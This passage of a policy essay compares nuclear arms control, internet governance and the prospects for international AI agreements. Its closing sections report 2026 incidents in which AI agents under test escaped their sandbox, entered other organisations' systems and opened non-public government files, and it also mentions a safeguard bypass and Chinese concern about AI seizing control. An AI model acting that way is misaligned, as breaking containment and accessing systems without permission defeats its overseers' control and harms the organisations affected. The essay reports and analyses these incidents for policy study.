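Rafael Harth raises a further difficulty in the replies. Nobody can look back on a history in which everyone died, so survivors would see a past without extinction however dangerous it had been. Lukas Finnveden works through an example with two hypotheses that start out equally likely:

| | Everyone survives | 5% survive | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity is competent | 70% | 20% | 10% |
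| Humanity is less competent | 10% | 20% | 70% |

An outside observer who saw that everyone had survived would raise the probability that humanity is competent from 50% to 87.5%, because that outcome is seven times as likely if humanity is competent. But a survivor who follows the self-sampling assumption reasons as if he were randomly chosen from the people alive in whatever world exists. Whether or not humanity is competent, most such people live in a world where everyone survived, since worlds with a catastrophe contain few people or none. Finding himself in such a world is therefore only weak evidence of competence, and his estimate rises only to about 52%.

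A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, also treats a person's existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. Because competence leaves more people alive, the rule favors it by exactly enough to cancel the earlier effect, and the answer returns to 87.5%. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right.

The disagreement matters less for nuclear war than for a danger that would leave nobody alive. Rohin Shah points out that no man-made disaster has killed even 10% of humanity, and that a disaster that size would have left many people alive to observe it. If the catastrophe in Finnveden's example always killed exactly a tenth of the population, the self-sampling rule would give about 87%, almost the same as the outside observer's answer. Shlegeris accepts much of this. He thinks a nuclear war would quite likely have left survivors, so the fact that none has happened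 still counts against his view.

Shah also distinguishes accidents from wars because nearly everyone wants to prevent an accident, while a war may serve somebody's interests. He therefore bases his optimism about high stakes mainly on accidents.

### Agreements before a disaster

Even if good judgement has prevented nuclear war, that judgement may not have depended on treaties. Fear of retaliation could have prevented war without any agreement. Factors other than treaties may also help explain why so few states have nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to stop weapons work, and many governments never wanted the bomb.

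The treaties show that bitter rivals can limit a dangerous technology without first suffering its worst consequences. But governments rarely acted on a forecast alone. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities in 1945, and the test ban followed years of measurable fallout and the Cuban missile crisis. Safeguards became stricter after inspectors found Iraq's hidden nuclear program. In each case, governments had seen some harm, or come close to it, while there was still time to respond.

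The clearest exception is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed them there. Both superpowers accepted it even though it didn't provide for inspecting satellites. Neither gave up anything it much wanted, because missiles on land and in submarines were cheaper and more accurate.

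## Internet governance, from shared standards to disputes over control

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately owned networks that exchange data using common rules. Governing it means agreeing on those rules, maintaining the central lists of names and addresses, and restraining what states and criminals do online. Engineers settled the rules largely without treaties. Governments argued for 18 years about who should oversee the lists, and they still break into one another's computers. The technology was the same in all three cases, so cooperation probably varied because of what each party stood to gain by refusing it.

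### Why common standards hold

A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging data, such as how to address a message and what to do if part of it goes missing. Suppose ten networks of equal size use one protocol, and each gains 1 for every other network it can reach. A network that drops the protocol loses 9, while each of the others loses only 1. Its departure is immediately obvious because its connections fail. The agreement therefore needs no inspectors or penalties. It also needs little trust, because the networks that remain lose only one connection each and face no new danger.

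Getting started is harder because, if switching to the protocol costs 3, a network gains by joining only once at least four others use it. The US Defense Department could push the early internet past that point because it paid for the ARPANET, the internet's main forerunner. It required the computers on the ARPANET to switch to the TCP/IP protocols by 1 January 1983.

People also disagreed about which protocols to adopt. European governments, and for a time the American government, backed OSI, a rival to TCP/IP, but OSI's committees worked slowly and TCP/IP was already running. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers, has written the internet's main standards since 1986. David Clark, one of its leading figures, summed up its method as "rough consensus and running code". Its standards are voluntary, but a network that ignores the basic ones can't communicate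 with the rest of the internet.

The same incentive makes an old standard hard to replace. In the 1990s the IETF published a new addressing system, IPv6, because the old one was running out of addresses. More than 25 years later, only about half of Google's users reach Google over it.

### A network built to survive broken links

In 1988 Clark, who had led work on the internet's protocols for most of the decade, listed the designers' goals. Their basic aim was to connect existing networks. Seven further goals followed in order of importance, from keeping communication going when some networks failed to tracking who used which resources. Protecting users from one another was not on the list. Clark attributed the order of the goals to the military setting, in which an enemy might destroy part of the network. The designers had planned much more for an attacker who cut links from outside than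 for one who was already connected.

ARPANET's designers had some warning about security. In December 1973 Bob Metcalfe, a young engineer who had just invented Ethernet, complained in a note to other ARPANET users that passwords were easy to guess. Two high school students in Los Angeles had already obtained the master password for one system.

The designers later gave the Washington Post several reasons for the gap. Clark said they had known about untrustworthy people but "thought we could exclude them". Vint Cerf, who designed TCP/IP with Robert Kahn, said "We didn't focus on how you could wreck this system intentionally", because getting it to work at all was hard enough. Cerf and Kahn had considered building in encryption, but it would have slowed the computers of the time, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the American government, wanted to keep the best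 methods secret.

So the weak security was partly deliberate, and a more secure network might have spread more slowly. The designers' main forecasting error was about who would use the network. They built it for a small community of researchers and military sites, and about six billion people are now online.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. He launched it from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to disguise its origin. The program got into computers by guessing passwords, exploiting flaws in two common programs, and using links between machines that accepted each other's users without a password.

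Morris apparently meant the worm to spread quietly. It checked whether a computer already had a copy, but administrators could have blocked it by making their machines falsely report one, so he had it install another copy every seventh time regardless. A machine that the worm reached 70 times would end up with about ten extra copies. He badly underestimated how often the worm would reach the same machine, and computers across the country slowed to a halt. A friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so congested that they arrived too late to help. The usual estimate of 6,000 infected computers rests on guesses that the internet had 60,000 machines and that a tenth of them were infected.

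Within weeks of the Morris worm attack, the Defense Department funded an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, which became the model for similar teams around the world. A court convicted the worm's author, Robert Morris, in 1990 and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine. But the worm did not change how engineers designed the network. In January 1989, two months after the attack, two engineers sketched the Border Gateway Protocol on napkins. Networks use this protocol to choose routes for data, but it originally had no way to check whether a network's claim to be the right route was true.

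In February 2008 Pakistan's state telecommunications company tried to block YouTube inside the country. It mistakenly told other networks that it was the best route to the site, and many users worldwide lost access for about two hours. Engineers had known of this weakness for years. The obstacle by then was inclination, because a network that filters out false routes pays for equipment and staff but mostly protects other networks. The signed records needed to check whether a network is a legitimate source for a route did not cover more than half of all routes until 2024.

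### One list of names

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A single list at the top of the system, the root zone, records who runs each ending, such as .org or .fr. With two competing lists, the same name could lead to different places. Everyone therefore benefits from one list, but somebody has to control it.

Until the late 1990s, Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California who worked under American government contracts, largely managed the internet's names and addresses. As the internet became commercial, the job came to involve disputes about trademarks and who could sell names. Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who took part in many of these disputes, recounts this history in his 2025 book *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace*. Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as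 Ever* quotes a passage from the book in which he writes that "what seemed small and technical turned out to be very big and political".

The Clinton administration did not want national regulators or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, to take over, so it invited the internet community to form a private non-profit body. This body, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), was created in 1998. Mueller told Hendrix (2025), in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, that Postel had picked its first board somewhat secretly. The Commerce Department insisted that ordinary users elect some of the directors. ICANN delayed, and when users voted several critics onto the board, the other directors isolated them and later abolished the elections.

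The American government had said it would complete the handover by September 2000, but it did not trust ICANN to govern itself and kept the right to approve changes to the list. In 2005 the Bush administration announced that it would keep this role indefinitely. The 1998 promise did not bind later administrations, which created a commitment problem.

U.S. officials described their approval of changes to the list of domain endings as clerical, but other governments worried about what Washington could do, such as deleting a rival country's ending. A country could have set up its own list, but its users would have risked losing contact with the rest of the internet. That risk, which also made protocols stable, kept other countries dependent on the United States.

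### From Tunis to Dubai

Governments raised the issue at the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations meeting held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. CircleID's *Internet Governance* points out that treaties had governed the post and the telephone for more than a century, so one country's special position was bound to cause trouble. The United States refused to give up that position. The summit left the question open and created the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and others could discuss the subject but not make decisions. The summit also endorsed a role for all these groups in governing the internet, an approach its supporters call the multistakeholder model.

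In December 2012 the ITU met in Dubai to revise its 1988 telecommunications treaty. Russia, China and several Arab states had drafted a proposal to give governments authority over internet names and addresses, but withdrew it during the conference. The provisions still in dispute included vague clauses on network security and unwanted bulk messages. Supporters said the clauses addressed practical problems such as spam, while Western governments feared they would be used to justify censorship. A non-binding resolution also gave the ITU a role in internet policy.

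The ITU's head had promised to avoid votes, but on the evening of 13 December Iran forced one on a sentence in the treaty's preamble about states' right of access to telecommunications services. The sentence passed by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions, and the United States announced that it would not sign the treaty. The next day, 89 of the 144 eligible countries signed. The 55 that did not included the United States, Britain, Japan and most of Europe.

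The split over the treaty had little practical effect. Countries that stayed out kept to the 1988 text, and data continued to cross borders because every network still used the same protocols. Governments could therefore disagree about the treaty without the disruption that a disagreement about protocols would have caused.

### Surveillance and the end of American oversight

Six months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, began leaking documents that showed how much internet traffic the agency collected, including the communications of Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. The surveillance destroyed much of other countries' confidence in the United States as a neutral caretaker, even though, as Mueller acknowledges, it did not depend on the government's power over ICANN. In October 2013 the heads of ICANN, the IETF and other technical bodies called for a faster end to the US government's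 special role.

In March 2014 the Commerce Department agreed to give up its oversight of the internet's domain name system, on condition that no government or group of governments took its place. Mueller traces the decision to the 2012 Dubai conference, where other governments repeatedly pointed out that the United States advocated private governance while keeping a veto. The CircleID article on internet governance gives more weight to the Snowden leaks. The announcement came 15 months after the conference and nine months after the first Snowden story, so its timing doesn't show which mattered more.

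At a conference in São Paulo that April, speakers from governments, business and civil society queued separately and took turns. ICANN then had to rewrite its rules so that the groups it served could remove directors and reject budgets. In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz and others argued that the handover would give Russia and China a chance to censor the internet. Four state attorneys general sued to stop it. Managing IP's *Domain name system transitions to private sector* reported that a judge rejected their challenge on the last day and that the contract expired at midnight, so American oversight ended on 1 October 2016.

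The United States gave up less in the transition than the long dispute suggests. It had rarely used its power openly, ICANN remained a California corporation under American law, and American companies still dominated the internet. The transition therefore shows that a state will give up a formal privilege that has become a diplomatic burden, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a weapon.

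The handover also helps separate distrust from other motives. Brazil had told Washington, in Mueller's paraphrase, that it could support private governance if the United States got out. For governments like Brazil's, distrust seems to have been the main obstacle, and ICANN gave them some reason for confidence in 2022 by refusing Ukraine's request to remove Russian domain names from the internet. Other governments kept seeking a bigger role for states. According to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), several have pressed repeatedly since 2005 for an intergovernmental version of the forum. They probably objected mainly to private control itself, although distrust may still play a part because ICANN is based in the United States.

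The twenty-year review of the World Summit, in December 2025, did not settle this disagreement. The United Nations General Assembly reaffirmed the multistakeholder model and made the forum permanent, but more than a dozen states expressed dissatisfaction with the text. Joanna Kulesza, a law professor, argues in CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* (2026) that the forum is now permanent but lacks authority, because governments now make the important rules through security policy and criminal law. ITU members met in Doha in November 2026 and considered changing how they review the telecommunications treaty, but the closing announcement still left questions about the agency's role in internet governance, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

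### Rules for states in cyberspace

Every country has a reason to want one working list of domain names. Cyberattacks are different because a state can gain a great deal by breaking into a rival's systems while its own stay safe. The victim may not notice for months and may struggle to prove who did it.

In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. Under these norms, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime, attack computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for harmful operations. On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all members to follow the norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

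The next group of experts, from 25 countries, failed to agree on a report in June 2017. The United States wanted the report to state how existing law on self-defence and armed conflict applied to cyberattacks. Cuba objected publicly that this would give powerful states an excuse to answer an alleged cyberattack with military force, and Russia and China had similar objections. Days later, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

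The norms are weak partly because states with strong cyber forces, including the United States, find those forces too useful to give up. Difficulty in identifying attackers is at most part of the explanation, since governments have publicly named the culprits in several of the worst attacks. A narrower bargain may have worked better for a time. In September 2015, after the United States had threatened sanctions, it and China promised not to steal commercial secrets for their companies. The security company FireEye counted more than 60 break-ins by groups based in China in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. But much of the fall came before the promise, and American officials later accused China of breaking it.

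UN talks resumed after 2017 and produced new consensus reports in 2021. In 2025 states agreed to create a permanent negotiating body, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. States found it easy to list threats, and *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, mentions shared worries about ransomware, undersea cables and the use of AI to find software flaws. But Russia wants legally binding rules, while most Western states want rules to stay voluntary, according to Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026).

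Governments also disagree about what counts as a threat. Western governments mainly want to protect networks and data. Kommersant reports that Russia put the use of technology to undermine sovereignty and interfere in internal affairs at the top of its list of threats. That category could cover foreign news and opinion as well as hacking. Russia and China have brought similar aims to the UN convention on cybercrime, which countries began signing in Hanoi in 2025. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to make it a crime to deliberately spread false information with AI.

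States even disputed who could attend the July meeting. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), whose own organisations were excluded, report in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* that states blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied, and that Russia blocked 43 of those 50. Any state can block an organisation without giving a reason. Kommersant adds that European states blocked some Russian groups.

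An easier test of the norms is whether states act against criminals on their own territory. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* describes fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos that have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020, often with the protection of local authorities. Its claim that "nothing has happened" is too strong, since Myanmar's army raided one of the largest compounds in October 2025. But the compounds had operated for years in known locations, so the delay had little to do with poor forecasting or difficulty detecting them.

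### The internet as a model for AI

Many people who helped build these institutions want to apply that experience to AI. Komaitis (2023), in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, concludes from it that AI governance should share decisions among governments, companies and others, include poorer countries from the start, and give civil society a real voice. Mueller adds that states often turn technologies into weapons or tools of surveillance, so handing AI to them may not make it safer. He thinks ICANN shows that private bodies can look after vital infrastructure and keep it out of most geopolitical disputes.

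How far the model carries over depends on which part of internet governance one has in mind.

| Task | What a party gains by breaking away | How soon others notice | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using common protocols | Very little, and it loses connections | At once | A stable voluntary agreement |
| Keeping one list of names | More control, but its users may be cut off | At once | One list, after a long dispute over who oversees it |
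| Restraint in cyberattacks | Secrets and military advantage | Often after months, if at all | Voluntary norms that states break |

Some coordination on AI resembles setting internet protocols. If developers and governments describe accidents in the same format, each can learn more from the others' reports. A limit on how capable AI systems may become is closer to restraint in cyberattacks, because a state that broke it secretly might gain a large advantage. ICANN's record is therefore good evidence about agreements on shared standards but weak evidence about agreements to limit capabilities.

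The internet also had unusually favourable origins. Charles Mok, a long-time participant in ICANN, writes in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that it grew out of an academic network, in a country whose government wanted to hand over the network's administration, among engineers who had spent years arguing about how to run it. Those engineers wanted a single worldwide internet, whereas hardly anyone wants a single worldwide AI, and most governments see several competing systems as a protection. DENIC, which runs Germany's .de names, reports a similar argument from computer scientists and technology companies that names and addresses need central coordination to work, while the data and algorithms behind AI do not.

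Critics also doubt that the internet's institutions are as open as they look. Sophia Bekele, whose company lost a long dispute over who would run the .africa domain, argues in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that the multistakeholder model can hide capture by companies or states. An independent panel found that ICANN's board had broken its own rules in her case, but the domain still went to another applicant. She says ICANN had advised the African Union to use ICANN's committee of governments to oppose her bid. Bekele has an obvious interest in the dispute, but she also cites other applicants who won their cases without getting what they wanted. Mueller defends the model but concedes that participating takes time and money, which gives specialists and businesses with a stake in the outcome more influence than the public. This would matter more for AI, where the companies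 with the most to spend on meetings would often be the ones that needed restraining.

Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former ICANN director, believes the principles of internet governance still apply to AI. But in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*, he concedes that governments could safely let engineers run the internet day to day because the risks were low, and that AI needs more binding rules. The internet's failures have been expensive but never catastrophic. After the Morris worm, administrators had most computers working again within days, and engineers have since spent decades repairing weaknesses that attackers exposed. Repairing weaknesses after they are exposed, like Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible, is of little use if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

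## Whether governments foresee catastrophic AI risk and want to limit it

How urgently governments need to act on AI depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it could come. Forecasters disagree widely about both.

### How far apart the forecasts are

The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from experts and from "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. In June 2026 it reported when they expected AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, expects much faster progress. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI overtakes the best human programmers early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year, though the group has since revised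 its dates.

Opinions about the effects of AI also differ widely. In Foreign Policy's *Governments Can’t Agree on What AI Actually Is* (2026), Sarosh Nagar contrasts the views of the economist Daron Acemoglu and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Acemoglu expects a modest economic effect over decades, mostly in some white-collar sectors, while Amodei expects AI to transform nearly all of the economy and society in a very short time.

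Estimates of the danger differ too. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster thought there was about a 2% chance that AI would cause a disaster killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the median AI expert said 12%. Both groups answered before ChatGPT came out, so they may have changed their minds since.

A gap of that size could determine what a government does. In the worked example of two racing states, a state gains an extra 1 by racing against a restrained rival and loses 20 in a disaster. If a state counts the whole loss and is sure its rival will hold back, it should hold back too when racing adds more than 5 percentage points to the chance of disaster. For a state that counts less of the loss, the added risk must be higher before holding back makes sense.

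| Share of the loss the state counts | Added risk above which it holds back | Its choice if the added risk is 2% | Its choice if the added risk is 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | Races | Holds back |
| Half | 10% | Races | Holds back |
| A quarter | 20% | Races | Races |

These figures somewhat overstate the case for restraint, because they were calculated as if holding back would remove the entire risk. A better forecast that settled the dispute would still matter to a government that counts at least half of the loss, because its decision depends on whom it believes, but a government that counts only a quarter would race either way.

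Discussion alone may not settle disagreements about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss the question for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' stayed close to 0.1%.

### What the UN's scientific panel is for

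The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". They may impose useless rules if they act early, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to preventable harm. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and, with the journalist Maria Ressa, co-chairs the UN's newer Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

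According to the United Nations, the General Assembly set up the 40-member panel in August 2025. Its job is to give every government the same independent assessment of what AI can do and what harm it might cause. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said it should help the world "separate facts from fakes". Countries with few AI experts of their own need this most, because they otherwise have to choose between the claims of companies, campaigners and foreign governments.

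In its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the panel warned that safety rules were struggling to keep up with AI and that the chance to set up effective global governance might not last (UN News, 2026). According to the journalist Olivia Le Poidevin, the dangers it listed included losing control of AI systems as they become more autonomous and deceptive. The panel also found that many countries cannot assess advanced systems, and that safety tools often rely on the limited test data that companies choose to disclose.

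The panel will also struggle with that shortage of data. Companies hold most of the evidence about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), and the panel has no obvious way to make them share it. The panel will probably help uninformed governments more than it helps the United States and China, which can question their own developers. If 22 people could not converge after eight weeks, a shared report is unlikely to bring well-informed governments to a single estimate, though it might rule out some of the excuses for not having one.

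### Incentives or beliefs

Researchers disagree about whether better information would lead to an agreement. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), blames the political economy of AI for the lack of one. The United States has many of the leading companies and can regulate them on its own, so it has no reason to constrain them through a treaty. China will not let outsiders examine confidential models. Middle powers want investment and access to the best systems, which makes them reluctant to press for strict rules. France and Germany, for instance, lobbied to weaken the European Union's requirements for the general-purpose models that other products depend on.

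Money adds to the imbalance between governments and companies. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Industry estimates put the big cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion, which is more per day than the Act's whole budget. A government that wanted to restrain these companies would have trouble hiring people to check on them.

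Nagar accepts that interests differ but thinks most writers underrate disagreement about what AI is. Some officials use the term for chatbots, some for ordinary statistical software and some for systems that would surpass humans. More important, they disagree about how fast and thoroughly AI will change the world. In the table's terms, Chatham House places governments in the bottom row, while Nagar places many of them higher up, where their choice depends on the forecast.

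In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, combines the two explanations. He argues that no major AI power has an incentive to offer terms that the others could accept. The United States might want concessions from other countries on manufacturing or military bases, but it doesn't want them to do anything more about AI. The United States would be suspicious of a Chinese plan, and countries that depend on American chips would avoid it. Middle powers lack the leverage and expertise to push the United States or China, which may see any attempt as a ploy to catch up.

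Leicht's second argument is that governments disagree about how important AI will be. His evidence is an American rule, since dropped, that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. If governments had understood what was at stake, he says, they would have bargained hard over their tier. (Some did protest, including Poland.) He adds that opinions would change during the years it takes to negotiate a treaty. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about product safety. When AI became a major political issue, national leaders reopened compromises their officials had already made, and the Act almost failed.

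The Chatham House argument is less clear-cut than its summary. The same paper concedes that international agreements "cannot proceed without shared basic assessments of risk" and that diplomats remain largely unaware of what AI implies. That is a failure of forecasting, at least among the people who would have to negotiate. Nagar's argument doesn't account for the possibility that a government that comes to share Amodei's view of how fast AI will advance may decide to race harder, as Britain and America did after correct warnings about the atomic bomb. Restraint depends on states agreeing that AI is dangerous, which they may not do even if they believe it will be powerful.

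If disagreement about AI is the main obstacle, governments that take the danger seriously should favour limits, whether or not they have leading AI companies, and should change their positions when new evidence appears. If incentives are the main obstacle, positions should depend on what each country would give up by accepting limits. Countries with leading companies should then resist limits even when they say AI is dangerous, and new evidence should mainly change the positions of countries with little to lose.

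### From Bletchley to Geneva

Governments have acknowledged the danger since at least November 2023. At the first AI safety summit, held that month at Bletchley Park in Britain, the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, "even catastrophic", harm. At a second summit, in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The promises were voluntary, and Nagar calls their enforcement shaky at best.

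The emphasis changed at the Paris summit in February 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement and the American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. In *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, Fuelle and Lang write that from the start of 2025, AI policy generally shifted towards winning a national race. The February 2026 summit in India had a more globally representative audience than the earlier ones, according to Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, but its commitments were also voluntary. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027.

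The United States signed a statement about catastrophic harm from AI in 2023 but refused to sign a milder one 15 months later, after a change of president. Ignorance alone is a hard way to explain this change, since AI had become more capable in between and the evidence of danger had hardly weakened. The new administration may have judged the danger differently, but it also said it had other priorities.

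The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in early July 2026. It covered the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights. In *The Internet Had a North Star*, Komaitis (2026) writes that the United States and China attended but were strikingly reluctant to make collective commitments. He blames "political unwillingness", not uncertainty about the technology.

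Komaitis also describes a disagreement that neither diagnosis fully explains. Delegates agreed that AI needs governing but not on what governing it should achieve. Many from developing countries were less worried about catastrophe than about being shut out of the benefits. A country can forecast the risk accurately and still hold that view. If its people stand to gain a great deal from cheap AI in hospitals and schools, and it has no say over how foreign companies build their systems, it will reasonably spend its effort on access. His account is one observer's impression of a short meeting, but the same disagreement appears in later UN discussions.

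### The American position

The American government has shown that it will restrict AI when it sees a threat to national security. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its most capable models, after a report that someone had found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* The order suggests that the administration does not see AI as ordinary software, but it restricted only access to the models and did not limit how capable companies could make them.

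The same month, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to some frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly rejected compulsory licences, as GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) explains.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of control:

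- Companies monitor their models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems.
- Outside auditors check it independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits.

The White House's accord with AI companies has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* said the White House was considering making the commitments legally binding, but by early December it had only agreed on deadlines with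 the companies. The companies promised to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The auditors could give the accord some practical effect, especially if they publish their findings. But a company can leave without penalty if it decides an audit is too awkward, and the accord does not limit how capable a company's models may become.

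On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name may be mostly promotion, but it does not suggest that the government agrees with Acemoglu. On speed and scale, the administration sounds closer to Amodei, and it still prefers self-policing. This favours the Chatham House diagnosis over Nagar's. However, the administration talks much more about AI's promise than about catastrophe, so it may still expect great power and little danger, which would put it in the left-hand column of the table.

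### What China has said

China's official documents describe the danger more bluntly. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, includes the possibility of AI systems acquiring resources on their own, copying themselves and trying to seize control from humans. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in October 2023, says AI should always remain under human control and supports talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI. A July 2025 action plan calls for systems to test AI for risks and for countries to share information about threats. That month China also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai.

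The same documents show what China wants in return. The 2023 initiative says all countries have an equal right to develop AI. It opposes forming "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back and using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains, both evident references to American limits on chip exports. An institution built on these principles would help China catch up, so China might support it for the relative gains even if it thought catastrophe unlikely.

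None of these documents contains an offer to cap what Chinese companies build or to let foreign inspectors check. They are good evidence that Chinese officials have considered the risk of losing control of AI, but weak evidence of how much China would give up to prevent it. Domestic rules are more informative because they burden Chinese companies regardless of what other countries do. GCSP reports that Chinese frameworks call for testing for dangerous capabilities before release and reporting serious incidents quickly. But a framework may be only guidance, so it matters whether a Chinese company has ever delayed a model because of one.

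### Agreement about misuse

GCSP argues that the major powers are beginning to agree on four catastrophic risks: cyberattacks on vital systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. Several countries also use similar definitions of the models that need scrutiny. One common reference point is training that uses about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

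If GCSP is right, Nagar overstates how little governments agree on. But a government can act on most of this list without restraining itself. Keeping models from terrorists limits what others can do, and the leading powers keep their advantage, much as the superpowers did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Losing control of a system is different, because the government's own country may be building it. GCSP concedes that this fourth risk is the most debated. The powers therefore agree most about the dangers that would require the least sacrifice from them, which is what the incentive diagnosis would predict. (It is also what one would expect if the evidence on misuse were simply better.)

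### Agents that broke out of their tests

Chatham House and Leicht expect serious international rules to come only after something goes wrong. Leicht recommends preparing narrow agreements in advance, so that leaders can adopt them at a crisis meeting. His model is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and won the support of the United States, China and Russia, although it did not last.

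Events in 2026 partly tested this idea. In July, within days of the Geneva meeting, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) that OpenAI was testing escaped from their closed environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic reported that systems it was testing had reached other organisations' computers after a configuration error gave them internet access. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government health statistics site. According to Biometric Update, the UN panel called the Hugging Face case "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how humans might lose control of AI.

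Wilkinson and colleagues list four features that make a crisis likely to produce lasting rules. They wrote in March, so they could not have fitted the list to these incidents, which happened later.

| Feature | How far the 2026 incidents had it |
|---|---|
| A problem nobody can deny, such as deaths or economic damage | Partly. The companies admitted the incidents, but an Australian review found that the agent had seen no sensitive personal data |
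| Similar harm to all the major powers | No. The known victims included an American company and the Australian government |
| A field with trusted technical experts | Yes. Cybersecurity has many |
| An existing body that can coordinate a response | Only in part. Countries have cyber agencies and AI institutes, but no international body can give orders to a developer |

If this reasoning is right, the incidents should have led to national measures and a good deal of diplomacy but no binding international agreement, which is roughly what happened.

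### What governments did next

In the United States, the White House accord includes a promise to stop models getting into computer systems in unintended ways, which looks like a direct response to the incidents. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies. Baker Botts links growing pressure from federal agencies to the incidents, but Axios reported that the commission's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, whose report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the beginning of February 2027.

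Other governments asked for more. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and 22 leaders signed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore and Australia. The signatories want developers to accept compulsory testing before release, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and make verification possible. The United States and China did not sign. On 26 September Singapore proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards, and 58 legislators from 36 countries had endorsed the idea by 23 November.

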